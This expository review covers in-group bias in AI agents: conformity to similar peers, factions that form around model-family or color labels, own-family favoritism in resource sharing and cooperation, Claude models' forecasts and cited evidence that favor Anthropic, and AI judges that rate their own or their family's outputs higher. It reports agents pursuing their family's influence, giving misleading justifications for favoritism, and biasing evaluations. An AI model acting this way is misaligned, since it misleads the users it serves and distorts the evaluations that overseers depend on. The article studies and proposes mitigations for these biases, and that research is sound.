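A correct answer from the similar peer greatly helped every model. A correct answer from the different peer raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only 5 points and did not help DeepSeek-V3, although it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 22 points. These effects are much larger than those in the single-peer test, probably because the agent now had to choose between two conflicting peers, and even a mild preference for one can decide that choice.

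Some of the preference may be sensible, because similar peers can have more relevant expertise. In the researchers' example, the software engineer's similar peer is a data scientist and the different peer is an artist. Averaging over many personas should cancel part of this effect, since an artist's similar peers would be other artists. The models were also playing characters, and a model that portrays a person convincingly may copy that person's trust in similar people. Soffer and colleagues reduced this problem by using the models' real identities in two of their three kinds of group.

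Lei and colleagues found that the simplest remedy worked best in GPT-4o. They told the agent not to let a shared background influence its judgment of a peer's accuracy. This lowered the tribe coefficient more than having the agent argue for and against each answer or imagine the views of a logician and a skeptic. But a lower coefficient does not guarantee better judgment, because it would also fall if the agent ignored both peers.

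### From scripted answers to working teams

In both studies, each peer gave one answer without explaining it and never replied. Peers in a working team can explain their answers, and a good explanation might outweigh a group label. But repeated exchanges could strengthen the bias, because each accepted answer from an insider becomes part of the record that agents read later.

Neither study tested the strongest models of 2026. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, larger models solved more of the questions alone, and each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. Lei and colleagues found that, across the 57 subjects of the MMLU test, GPT-4o favored similar peers more where its own accuracy was lower, with a correlation of −0.70. Stronger models may therefore show little bias on these questions but still rely on group labels when a question is hard for them.

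## Factions and favoritism between model families

When all the agents in a group are real, they choose whom to write to and whom to support, so a label can change how the whole group works together. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma et al., 2026) tested whether showing agents one another's model family leads to factionalism, in which a working group splits into clusters of agents that share a label. The groups had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five open-weight families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and, in the largest groups, GLM.

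### Two games about agreeing

In the first game, the agents elect a leader. Each round, every agent votes for a candidate, then sends its vote and a short message to two peers of its choice. The group succeeds if at least three quarters of the agents back the same candidate within 20 rounds. In the second game, Exclusion, the agents vote to remove one another, and each removal requires about two thirds of the votes. The group succeeds if it shrinks to the size of its smallest model family within the time limit. The rules don't reward agents for supporting their own family.

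The researchers ran each configuration 50 times. In unlabeled groups, agents knew one another only by names such as agent_3. In labeled groups, the prompt stated the agent's own family and printed each peer's family beside its name. In a third condition, the researchers shuffled the family names so that every agent had a false one. They also repeated the labeled and shuffled conditions with colors, such as teal and coral, in place of family names.

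### Measuring a faction

The researchers turn the record of each game into an agreement graph. The arrow from agent i to agent j has the weight

w(i → j) = (times j's next vote matched the vote i sent) / (times i wrote to j)

Suppose two agents labeled Qwen (Q1 and Q2) and two labeled Gemma (G1 and G2) exchange messages for ten rounds. The table shows how often each recipient's next vote matched the sender's.

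| Sender | To Q1 | To Q2 | To G1 | To G2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | – | 8 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Q2 | 7 of 10 | – | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| G1 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | – | 9 of 10 |
| G2 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 8 of 10 | – |

The four weights within families average 0.8 and the eight weights between families average 0.4. The edge density ratio is the first average divided by the second, which is 2 here. A ratio of 1 would mean that agents agreed with other families as much as with their own.

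The second measure ignores the labels at first. An algorithm sorts the agents into clusters that often agree, using the number of matches in both directions. Q1 and Q2 matched 15 times and G1 and G2 matched 17 times, while no mixed pair matched more than 5 times, so the algorithm would find the two families. A score called adjusted mutual information then compares the clusters with the labels:

AMI = (I − E) / (M − E)

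I is the information that the clusters and labels share, E is the average of I when the labels are shuffled, and M is the highest value I could have. In this example M is 1 bit. Clusters that match the labels have an I of 1 bit, so they score 1. Four agents can form two pairs in three ways, only one of which matches the labels, so E is 1/3. If each cluster contained one Qwen and one Gemma agent, I would be 0 and the score would be −0.5. Clusters unrelated to the labels score 0 on average.

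Del Giudice and colleagues report factionalism only when both measures pass their statistical tests. Even then, the graph does not isolate persuasion, because two agents that both back their own family's candidate from the start will match without influencing each other. Pairs that never communicate also count as zero in the edge density ratio, so the ratio rises if agents write more to their own family. This matters most in large groups, because an agent with 24 peers can write to at most 16 of them in an eight-round game.

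### What the names cost

None of the 12 unlabeled configurations showed factionalism, and their AMI scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.08. With true family names, all 12 showed factionalism, with scores of 0.24 to 0.53 in the leader election and 0.55 to 0.76 in Exclusion. Factionalism was about as strong when all families had the same number of agents, so it did not depend on one family having a majority.

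The names also made groups slower and less successful. The table includes a third task, in which groups answered 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond test by electing a leader whose answer counted for everyone. Tokens are the word fragments that models generate.

| Task | Agents | Success without names | Success with names | Tokens without names | Tokens with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
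| Leader election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 91,000 | 161,000 |
| Leader election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 114,000 | 208,000 |
| Leader election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 216,000 | 403,000 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% | 166,000 | 227,000 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 50% | 219,000 | 295,000 |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | 623,000 | 711,000 |
| Science questions | 9 | 82% | 75% | 316,000 | 346,000 |
| Science questions | 12 | 72% | 64% | 395,000 | 430,000 |

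Across the two games, average success fell from 96% to 81%, and groups used 55% more tokens. The success averages leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which almost every group failed. Much of the fall came from Exclusion with 12 agents, while groups of nine still elected a leader 96% of the time.

On the science questions, a group could fail by electing an agent with a wrong answer or by electing nobody. The published success rates combine the two, so some of the loss may come from deadlock rather than worse answers. One transcript does show a family name leading an agent to a wrong answer. A Qwen agent with the right answer voted for a Qwen peer with a wrong one, reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable". After two Qwen agents sent it the wrong answer, the agent adopted it, and the group later elected the mistaken peer. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it does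 not show how often this happens.

### The name or the model?

Shuffling the names tests whether models cluster because of the family label or because models from one family reason or write alike. The researchers compared the same clusters from each game with both the false names and the true families. The clusters matched the false names, with scores of 0.18 to 0.35 in the leader election and 0.55 to 0.69 in Exclusion. For true families, 10 of the 12 scores were between 0.03 and 0.13, too weak to count as factionalism.

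The two exceptions were groups of nine with four, three and two agents per family. If every agent must have a false name and the number of agents with each name stays the same, all the members of one family share a false name. The false names therefore overlap with the true families, which explains the higher scores.

The false names probably also changed which family the agents identified as their own. When the researchers gave models a false family name and asked which family they belonged to, the models repeated the false name in 78% of answers and gave the true one in 11%.

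Colors also caused factionalism, so names can have this effect without a reputation. In Exclusion, shuffled colors produced scores of 0.72 to 0.95, higher than the scores for shuffled family names.

A further test, which avoids some of the graph's weaknesses, measured how much probability an agent's model gave to each peer's vote just before the agent responded. In groups of 12, agents gave more probability to the votes of peers that shared their visible name, even when the name was false. The models also predicted messages from their own true family slightly better, but this effect did not shift when the names were false.

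How strongly a group splits depends on which models are in it. Removing Gemma lowered the scores for nine agents electing a leader under true names from 0.43 and 0.53 to 0.24 and 0.27, but the groups still met the standard for factionalism.

### Did the agents have a reason to split?

Del Giudice and colleagues describe the two games as having no stakes for any family. But in the leader-election prompt, the leader is the group's only direct channel to humans and will relay their orders, so an agent could reasonably care who gets the job. The prompt also doesn't present the lack of a leader as a failure, since the process "simply concludes" if nobody wins. In one game, a Qwen model labeled as GPT wrote that supporting a Qwen representative "weakens our collective influence". It may have been pursuing what it took to be its family's interest rather than misjudging its peers.

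Factions could also result from attempts to coordinate. Agents choosing among a dozen nearly identical candidates need some way to narrow their options, and a shared label is an obvious one. But each family then starts with a different candidate, and the group deadlocks. Chen suggested something similar about dividing points. Researchers could test this explanation by giving a single agent a distinctive label. If agents use labels to coordinate, the group should elect that agent quickly.

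The science questions gave agents a clearer shared goal than the leader election did, but groups with true names still split, with scores of 0.28 to 0.40. The election's unusual stakes therefore can't explain all of the factionalism.

### Hiding names from agents but not from the operator

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model family names from the agents but keeping them in the operator's software for assigning work and tracing faults. This arrangement prevented factionalism in every configuration they tested. The operator also needs the names to tell when agents that agree are copies of one model, since their agreement may amount to a single opinion.

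Hiding names can remove useful information. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that a model's provider explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size, reasoning ability or generation did, so knowing the provider could help an agent choose a partner. Del Giudice and colleagues suggest showing agents descriptions of relevant abilities instead, but they did not test this. A description shared by several agents, such as "strong at mathematics", may divide the group just as a color does. Showing a separate track record for each agent would avoid a shared label.

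Agents might also reveal their model families. No message named a family in the unlabeled games with 12 agents, but those games were short and agents had little reason to discuss their origins. In a long software project, file headers or signatures could identify an agent's family. Chen found that agents can favor their group even without visible labels if a record lets them recognize its members.

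Telling agents to ignore model names is less reliable than removing the names. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had coding agents choose the best answers from a file that also named a supposed author model for each answer. Both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex favored certain names. Telling the agents to load only the columns appropriate for a fair assessment removed this bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers, which kept the names out of their input, removed it in both.

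### Helping a model from the same family

Even without factions, an agent can treat a peer better because of the peer's model family. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied welfare regard, a disposition to consider, for another being's own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm it. They tested five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven settings, each with one model responding to another.

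In the manager setting, a subagent receives hostile comments on its code, and the manager can comfort it or file a complaint. In one of three coworker settings, an agent can give up its place in a queue for computing time so that another agent can work. The other settings include a peer struggling with a proof, an argument between two agents that the model is monitoring, and requests to design experiments that might distress the model being studied.

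Averaged across settings, Opus 4.8 showed apparent welfare regard 38% of the time, compared with 27% to 32% for the other models. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated their own family better than others, while Grok 4.3 treated other Grok models worse. The average gap between own-family and other-family recipients was at most 13 percentage points. Opus 4.8 showed apparent regard 48% of the time toward Claude models and 36% toward other models.

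These averages combine settings with very different results. Opus 4.8 favored Claude models in five of the seven settings, but the gap in the monitoring setting did not reappear when the researchers repeated the test. Gemini's preference came mainly from the manager and peer settings.

Swapping the labels again showed that the recipient's name mattered more than its actual model. In a procurement setting with coworkers, Opus 4.8 gave resources 51% of the time when the recipient was GPT-5.5 labeled as Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time when it was Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5. The recipient's actual model had no significant effect, although the two models behaved differently.

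Instructions could outweigh this preference. In another coworker setting, Opus 4.8 nearly always shared computing capacity when its role was to look after every agent's results, but almost never when it was responsible only for its own service. The gap in sharing between Claude and GPT recipients was largest when the prompt included little detail about Opus 4.8's role. Developers who want fair sharing may therefore do better to specify how agents should divide resources than to let the agents decide.

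### Why favoritism does not reveal a motive

Cassel and colleagues measured behavior that looks like concern for another model, but they stress that the motive could be something else. A model may comfort a distressed subagent because people do so in its training text, or because it has learned to be helpful to everyone. It may share resources to get the work done faster. Favoring its own family could reflect a sense of shared identity or trust in a peer that probably reasons the same way.

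In the procurement setting, Opus 4.8 justified giving resources to peers labeled as Claude as "maximizing efficiency" in 76% of sessions. When peers had other labels, it justified keeping the resources by citing a need to focus on its own task in 87% of sessions. It rated Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as about equally capable, so a belief that Claude was more capable is unlikely to explain the difference in treatment. Across all settings with a Claude recipient, it acknowledged that identity had influenced it in about 10% of transcripts and did not mention identity at all in 71%. The researchers had only summaries of its reasoning, so the true rate of acknowledgment could be higher.

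Loyalty to the company that made the model is another possible motive. Betley and colleagues tested for it with no other models present. In one test, a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. The forecast should not depend on which company the user names, but Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

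The bias also affected which evidence a model presented. A user with an interesting job asked for research on whether to leave it for a duller, better-paid one. One relevant paper argues that employees can reshape their work to make it more meaningful, an argument that makes the duller job look more acceptable. Claude Fable 5 cited this paper in 50% of responses when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic.

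Given these results, company loyalty plausibly explains part of Claude's preference for Claude. It explains Gemini's behavior less well, since Gemini favored other Gemini models but not Google. A model can therefore favor its own family without favoring the company that made it. The researchers developed most of the tests on Claude first, so the results don't fairly rank the companies' models.

### Playing against a copy

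An agent can also cooperate with a similar peer out of self-interest. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But suppose an agent that plans to defect believes that, if it switches to cooperating, its partner will switch too with probability b and otherwise still defect. Its expected payoff from cooperating is then

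2b + 0 × (1 − b) = 2b

which is more than the 1 point from mutual defection whenever b is above one half. This reasoning is controversial, because an agent's choice does not cause its partner to choose the same way. It needs no affection for the partner, though.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0%, first reached full cooperation at scores of 60% to 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at a score of 100%, so greater similarity did not always increase cooperation.

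The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff and rarely the joint one. Kundu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) in which cooperation depended on whether agents expected to reason alike rather than on whether they were the same model. However, the Gemini and Claude models also responded to irrelevant similarity, cooperating more at high scores even when the prompt said the scores came from comparing random coin tosses.

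Telling models that they are playing themselves has less consistent effects. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had two agents play a game in which each gets 10 points per round and can put some into a shared pot. Each point in the pot gives each agent 0.8 points, so an agent earns the most by keeping its points, unless its partner makes the same choice it does. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3, and told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself.

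When both agents were instructed to maximize their own points, the models contributed an average of 2.0 to 3.3 points more per round if told they were playing themselves. When both were instructed to put the common good first, they contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less. The researchers then reworded the prompt, stopped reminding agents who the other player was, and no longer asked for reasoning. After these changes, telling models they were playing themselves changed no model's contribution by more than about 0.6 points in the same two pairings. The large effects may therefore have come from repeatedly reminding agents of the other player's name.

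Even when copies of a model try to cooperate, reasoning alike helps only if they need to make the same choice. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that their partners ran the same model, then had them play single-round games without communicating. A score of 0 matched a standard prediction for players who choose independently, 1 was the best joint result and −1 the worst. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in nearly every two-player game. Several small open-weight models did well when they had to match but scored below −0.5 when they had to choose different actions, because both copies tended to make the same choice. The study didn't test models without telling them they were playing a copy, so it can't show how much this information affected the scores.

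### Model names and bare labels in costly choices

Chen found that arbitrary group labels had much less effect when agents could keep points for themselves. Opus 4.8's treatment of its procurement coworkers seems to conflict with this finding. A name change shifted its giving by 36 percentage points, even though sharing could set back its own work.

The most likely explanation is that a model name, unlike a color, can help an agent predict how a peer will act. An Opus 4.8 agent has reason to expect that another Opus 4.8 will think similarly, and Kundu and colleagues' results show that many models will take a serious risk on that basis. In Chen's study, all the agents in a society ran the same model, so they could not use group labels to tell which peers were more like them.

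The factions among Del Giudice and colleagues' agents fit Chen's results more easily. Agents lost nothing by voting, and colors could split a group as effectively as family names did. The games also lasted many rounds, so agents could respond to the support their group had already shown, as many of Chen's agents did.

Differences between the models may also matter. Chen tested Claude Opus 5.5 and found no label effect in either version of the task, while Cassel and colleagues tested the earlier Opus 4.8. The newer model may favor its own family less, or it may ignore arbitrary labels but still respond to the name Claude.

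Repeating the procurement test with colors as well as model names, while varying how much an agent gives up by sharing, would help separate these explanations. In a version of the monitoring setting, Cassel and colleagues varied how many other conversations went unreviewed when the model stepped in to stop a hostile exchange. Opus 4.8 always stepped in when the number was below three, and did so less often as it rose toward 200. But that test measured its overall willingness to help, so we don't know whether its preference for Claude also shrinks as helping leaves more conversations unreviewed.

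## AI judges that prefer their own output or family

An AI judge may overrate answers that it or another model in its family wrote. Developers use AI judges to rank models, select training data and decide whether a draft is good enough, because there is too much text for people to read. A judge with this bias would distort all of these decisions.

### How to tell bias from quality

A judge receives a question, one or more answers and usually a rubric (a list of criteria). It may score each answer, choose the better of two, or rank a longer list. The order of the answers can change the result, so researchers usually show each pair in both orders or shuffle the list. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that four open-weight judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the two answers swapped places.

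Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others, and family preference is the same tendency toward other models of its family. Researchers can measure either one by comparing judges on the same answers. If S(j, f) is the average score that judge j gives to answers from source f, then

preference(f) = S(f, f) − average of S(j, f) over the other judges j

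Every judge reads the same answers, so differences in their quality cancel out. Suppose three families, A, B and C, each supply a judge and a set of answers, and the judges give these scores out of 10:

| Judge | A's answers | B's answers | C's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Each judge scores its own family's answers exactly one point higher than the other two judges do. The other judges give A's answers 8, B's answers 7 and C's answers 5, while judge A gives its own family 9 and judge C gives its own family 6. Judge A looks heavily biased because it gives the other families an average of 6, but two points of that 3-point gap exist because A's answers are better. Judge C looks biased against its own family because it gives the other families' better answers an average of 7.5.

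The formula works here because all three judges give the same average score, 7. If judge C added two points to every score, its measured preference would rise from 1 to 3 without any change in favoritism. Researchers can avoid this by using ranks or by adjusting for each judge's usual score. The formula also uses the other judges' scores as the standard of quality, so if judge A correctly noticed a strength that B and C overlooked, its higher score would count as bias.

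### Eight models ranking one another

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. The positions in the table follow from the published win rates and differences.

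| Model | Own answer beats a rival | Position from itself | Position from the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
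| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

The differences lead to different conclusions than the win rates, which alone would suggest that Opus 5 is the most biased judge and that the Qwen models are biased against themselves. But the differences can also mislead. Opus 5 placed its own answer first almost every time, so its difference could hardly have been larger than 0.97. An unbiased judge that always recognized the best answer could get the same result if the other judges were less accurate or promoted their own answers. The Qwen models' differences could come from partly random ranking, which pulls every answer toward the middle of the list and so raises a weak answer even without favoritism.

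The two GPT-5.6 models show the clearest self-preference. The other judges ranked Sol's answers near the middle, at 4.7, while Sol ranked its own answers at 1.7. A ceiling effect or random ranking would not easily produce that gap.

A judge's scores could hide a bias toward its own answers that its rankings revealed. On a 5-point scale, Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but still ranked them above 93.7% of rivals because it graded the rivals even more harshly.

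The average of 1.22 is also slightly inflated. When a judge promotes its own answer, it pushes the other seven down, which makes the models that wrote them look more biased than they are. Allowing for this, a judge moves its own answer up by about 1.07 positions.

Self-preference was about the same without a rubric, at 1.26 positions. It was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions, when the models conducted simulated consultations with patients instead of answering single questions. Ansari and colleagues have not yet finished comparing the rankings with physicians' judgments, so their results show that judges rank their own answers higher than other judges do, but not which judge is right about any one answer.

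### When the judge is told who wrote the answer

A judge can favor its own work because someone tells it which work is its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with material that contains no trace of a model's writing style. They gave ten models a pool of 200 prewritten sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style, and asked each model to pick the 20 most useful for a story. The models then rated one another's selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence.

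Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Much of this reflected quality, since Kimi K2.6, which had the largest gap, also received some of the highest scores from nearly every other judge. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the judges' generosity, Chae and colleagues still found a self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. When they kept all ten judges but let the size of the bias vary by judge, they also found no significant average preference.

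The researchers then paired selections that a judge had rated about equally and labeled each one either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points compared with the other label, while the true source had no significant effect.

Six judges raised their scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labeled as their own, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labeled as another model's, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels. Asking a model in a pipeline to improve "your previous draft" may therefore change how it grades that draft.

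The effect was weaker for longer texts. When judges rated research proposals from 1 to 10, labeling a proposal as the judge's own work raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

Ansari and colleagues seem to contradict this. When they showed their judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions on the same 200 questions. But they labeled the answers with model names, and a model does not necessarily connect a name like "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself. Names also have reputations. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which the name Claude raised scores from several judges and the name Gemini lowered them. The tasks also differed, and a judge that compares eight full answers has more information than one that rates a single list of sentences.

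### When the judge responds to style or familiarity

Most of the self-preference in the medical rankings appeared without any names, so the answers themselves must have caused it. Two early explanations are that judges recognize their own writing and that they like text they find familiar.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed pairs of news summaries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In each pair, the model being tested had written one summary, and a person or another model had written the other. Separate prompts asked the model which summary was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Training on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

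The researchers suggest that recognition causes the preference. But the questions testing recognition and preference had almost the same format, so training a model to choose its own summary in answer to one could also have made it choose that summary in answer to the other. The researchers also tested labels naming each summary's author. Swapping the names reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one set of news articles, but made no clear difference on a second set or for Llama 2.

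Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity as the explanation instead. They compared eight models' verdicts with people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the rival's, it agreed 42.5% of the time. Wataoka and colleagues define bias as the difference between these rates, 0.52 for GPT-4. Three of the weaker models had negative scores.

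Here too, a model can appear biased toward its own answers because they are good. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, or 88%. Suppose its answer was really better in 95% of pairs, and voters chose the worse answer 8% of the time. Most of the votes against GPT-4 would then be mistakes. A judge that always picked the better answer would agree with only 38% of those votes, and its bias score would be 0.62, higher than GPT-4's.

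To measure familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues used perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ log p(i)]

Here n is the number of tokens in the text and p(i) is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the earlier ones. Most of the judges the researchers could test favored low-perplexity answers more than people did, usually to the same degree whether or not the answer was their own. If this explanation is right, a judge favors its own text only because that text is usually the easiest for it to predict. The researchers could not test this on the model with the largest bias, because the necessary probabilities are not available for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

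Later tests suggest that familiarity partly explains the preference. In Awuni and colleagues' study, judges gave each token in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, and what remained was still significant. The reduction doesn't prove that familiarity caused that share of the effect, because clear writing may be both easier to predict and better.

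*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared judges' own outputs with others that were equally easy to predict. Among the most predictable outputs, self-preference remained clear on programming tasks but almost vanished on medical ones. It was stronger for outputs the judge recognized as its own, which gives some support to Panickssery and colleagues' explanation.

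Some apparent self-preference is probably just guessing. Researchers often look for cases where a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a right one. But a question that a model answered wrongly is usually hard for that model, and a judge that can't tell which answer is right will choose its own half the time without favoring it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four well-known experiments, correcting for this. Uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured bias, and half the results were no longer significant.

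A judge may also approve its own answer because it reaches the same conclusion again when checking. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images without being told who had written them. On average, they favored their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong. A model that misreads an image may misread it again when checking, whatever the answer's style.

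### Family preference in panels

Awuni and colleagues separated family preference from self-preference by having no judge grade its own answers. They used four open-weight model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family's judge compared answers from every pair of families to 194 questions, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. An answer scored 1 if it won in both orders, and each answer scored 0.5 for a tie if the winner changed with the order.

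The table shows the average support for each family's answers. The last column, the misleading measure, compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others.

| Family | Support from own judge | Support from other judges | Family preference (points) | Own family minus others, same judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
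| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The Qwen and Yi judges favored their own families equally. The misleading measure makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi neutral because Qwen had the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. To check whether quality explained the remaining preference, the researchers had people compare some of the answers without knowing which model had written them. Adjusting for these people's verdicts did not reduce the family effect.

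The true preference may be larger than these figures suggest, because a pair counted as a tie whenever the judge picked a different winner after the order of the answers was reversed. Gemma's judge changed its verdict in 78.8% of pairs, mostly because it favored whichever answer came first. In the pairs where judges chose the same answer both times, the average family preference was 21.1 points, compared with 6.7 across all pairs. But these pairs are not a fair sample, because they come mostly from the more consistent judges and may include the easier choices.

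Awuni and colleagues also found that panels with one judge related to a candidate reached a different outcome from the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Favoritism probably does not explain all of this, because removing one family from the balanced panel also changed up to 13.4% of outcomes.

The medical rankings also suggest a family effect, of 1.27 positions, but that figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 12 models that write and grade image captions. After the researchers adjusted for how generously each judge graded and for each model's average score, all 12 rated their own captions relatively highly. Some related models also favored one another, perhaps because they share components and training data.

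### Are stronger judges fairer?

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as judges on pairs of answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25. To measure self-preference, they counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own.

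Eight judges favored themselves, nine favored their rivals, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest preference for itself, at 30.7 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for others, at 22.9 points.

Judges that could recognize a much better answer were not always fair. Yang and colleagues also gave the 20 judges pairs in which one answer was much better, and 13 chose it at least 80% of the time. LongCat did best, at 87%. Of the 13, six favored themselves and four favored rivals by more than 8 points, while three did neither.

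The figures for individual models are less reliable. The researchers argue that their subtraction removes a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers. But if a judge likes long answers and also writes them, it will choose its own more often, and comparisons between other models' answers will not reveal this. By the same logic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have preferred rivals because its answers suited GPT-5 and Gemini better than they suited its own standards. (Some of the published results also conflict. One Qwen model has an overall preference of 12.4 points, but between 33.6 and 54.0 points on each of the three task types that make up 86% of the questions.)

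A judge can also favor its own answers while giving similar models lower scores than expected. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) compared three ordinary language models, which write one token after another, with three diffusion models, which fill in many tokens at once. They estimated each judge's bias toward its own answers separately from its bias toward other models of the same type. Five of the six judges favored their own answers, and the average bias was 0.38 points on a 10-point scale. DiffusionGemma gave other diffusion models 0.46 points less than expected, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave other ordinary models 0.21 points less than expected. These types are much broader than model families, so the result does not contradict Awuni and colleagues.

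### A shared taste for AI-written text

Judges may also favor AI-written text in general. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same models then chose between a human's description and a model's, shown in both orders. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Laurito and colleagues warn that AI agents making purchases or hiring decisions could disadvantage people who write without AI.

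*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed the data to test whether each model especially liked its own descriptions, which was possible because every model judged every other model's text. After adjusting for how appealing each writer's text was and how much each judge liked AI text, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. This difference was not statistically significant, and the analysis would very probably have detected a 5-point effect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only pair from the same company, did not favor each other either.

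These five models, all from 2024 or earlier, all preferred AI writing but had no detectable favorite among the writers. Żatuchin discloses running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. This question matters to that business, but the underlying data are public.

The result is compatible with the self-preference that Ansari and colleagues found in newer models. Laurito and colleagues' judges always chose between an AI description and a human one, so they never compared their own text with another model's. A mild preference for their own style could be hard to detect when they were likely to choose any AI description over the human one.

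Length may explain part of this preference. In the medical rankings, doubling an answer's length was associated with an improvement of 1.31 positions. Ansari and colleagues also cite a study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) in which AI judges favored AI-written clinical answers over human ones, mainly because of their length and language. Some of the judges gave long answers high scores even when the researchers had paired those answers with unrelated questions.

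### Hiding authors, rotating judges and using checkable tasks

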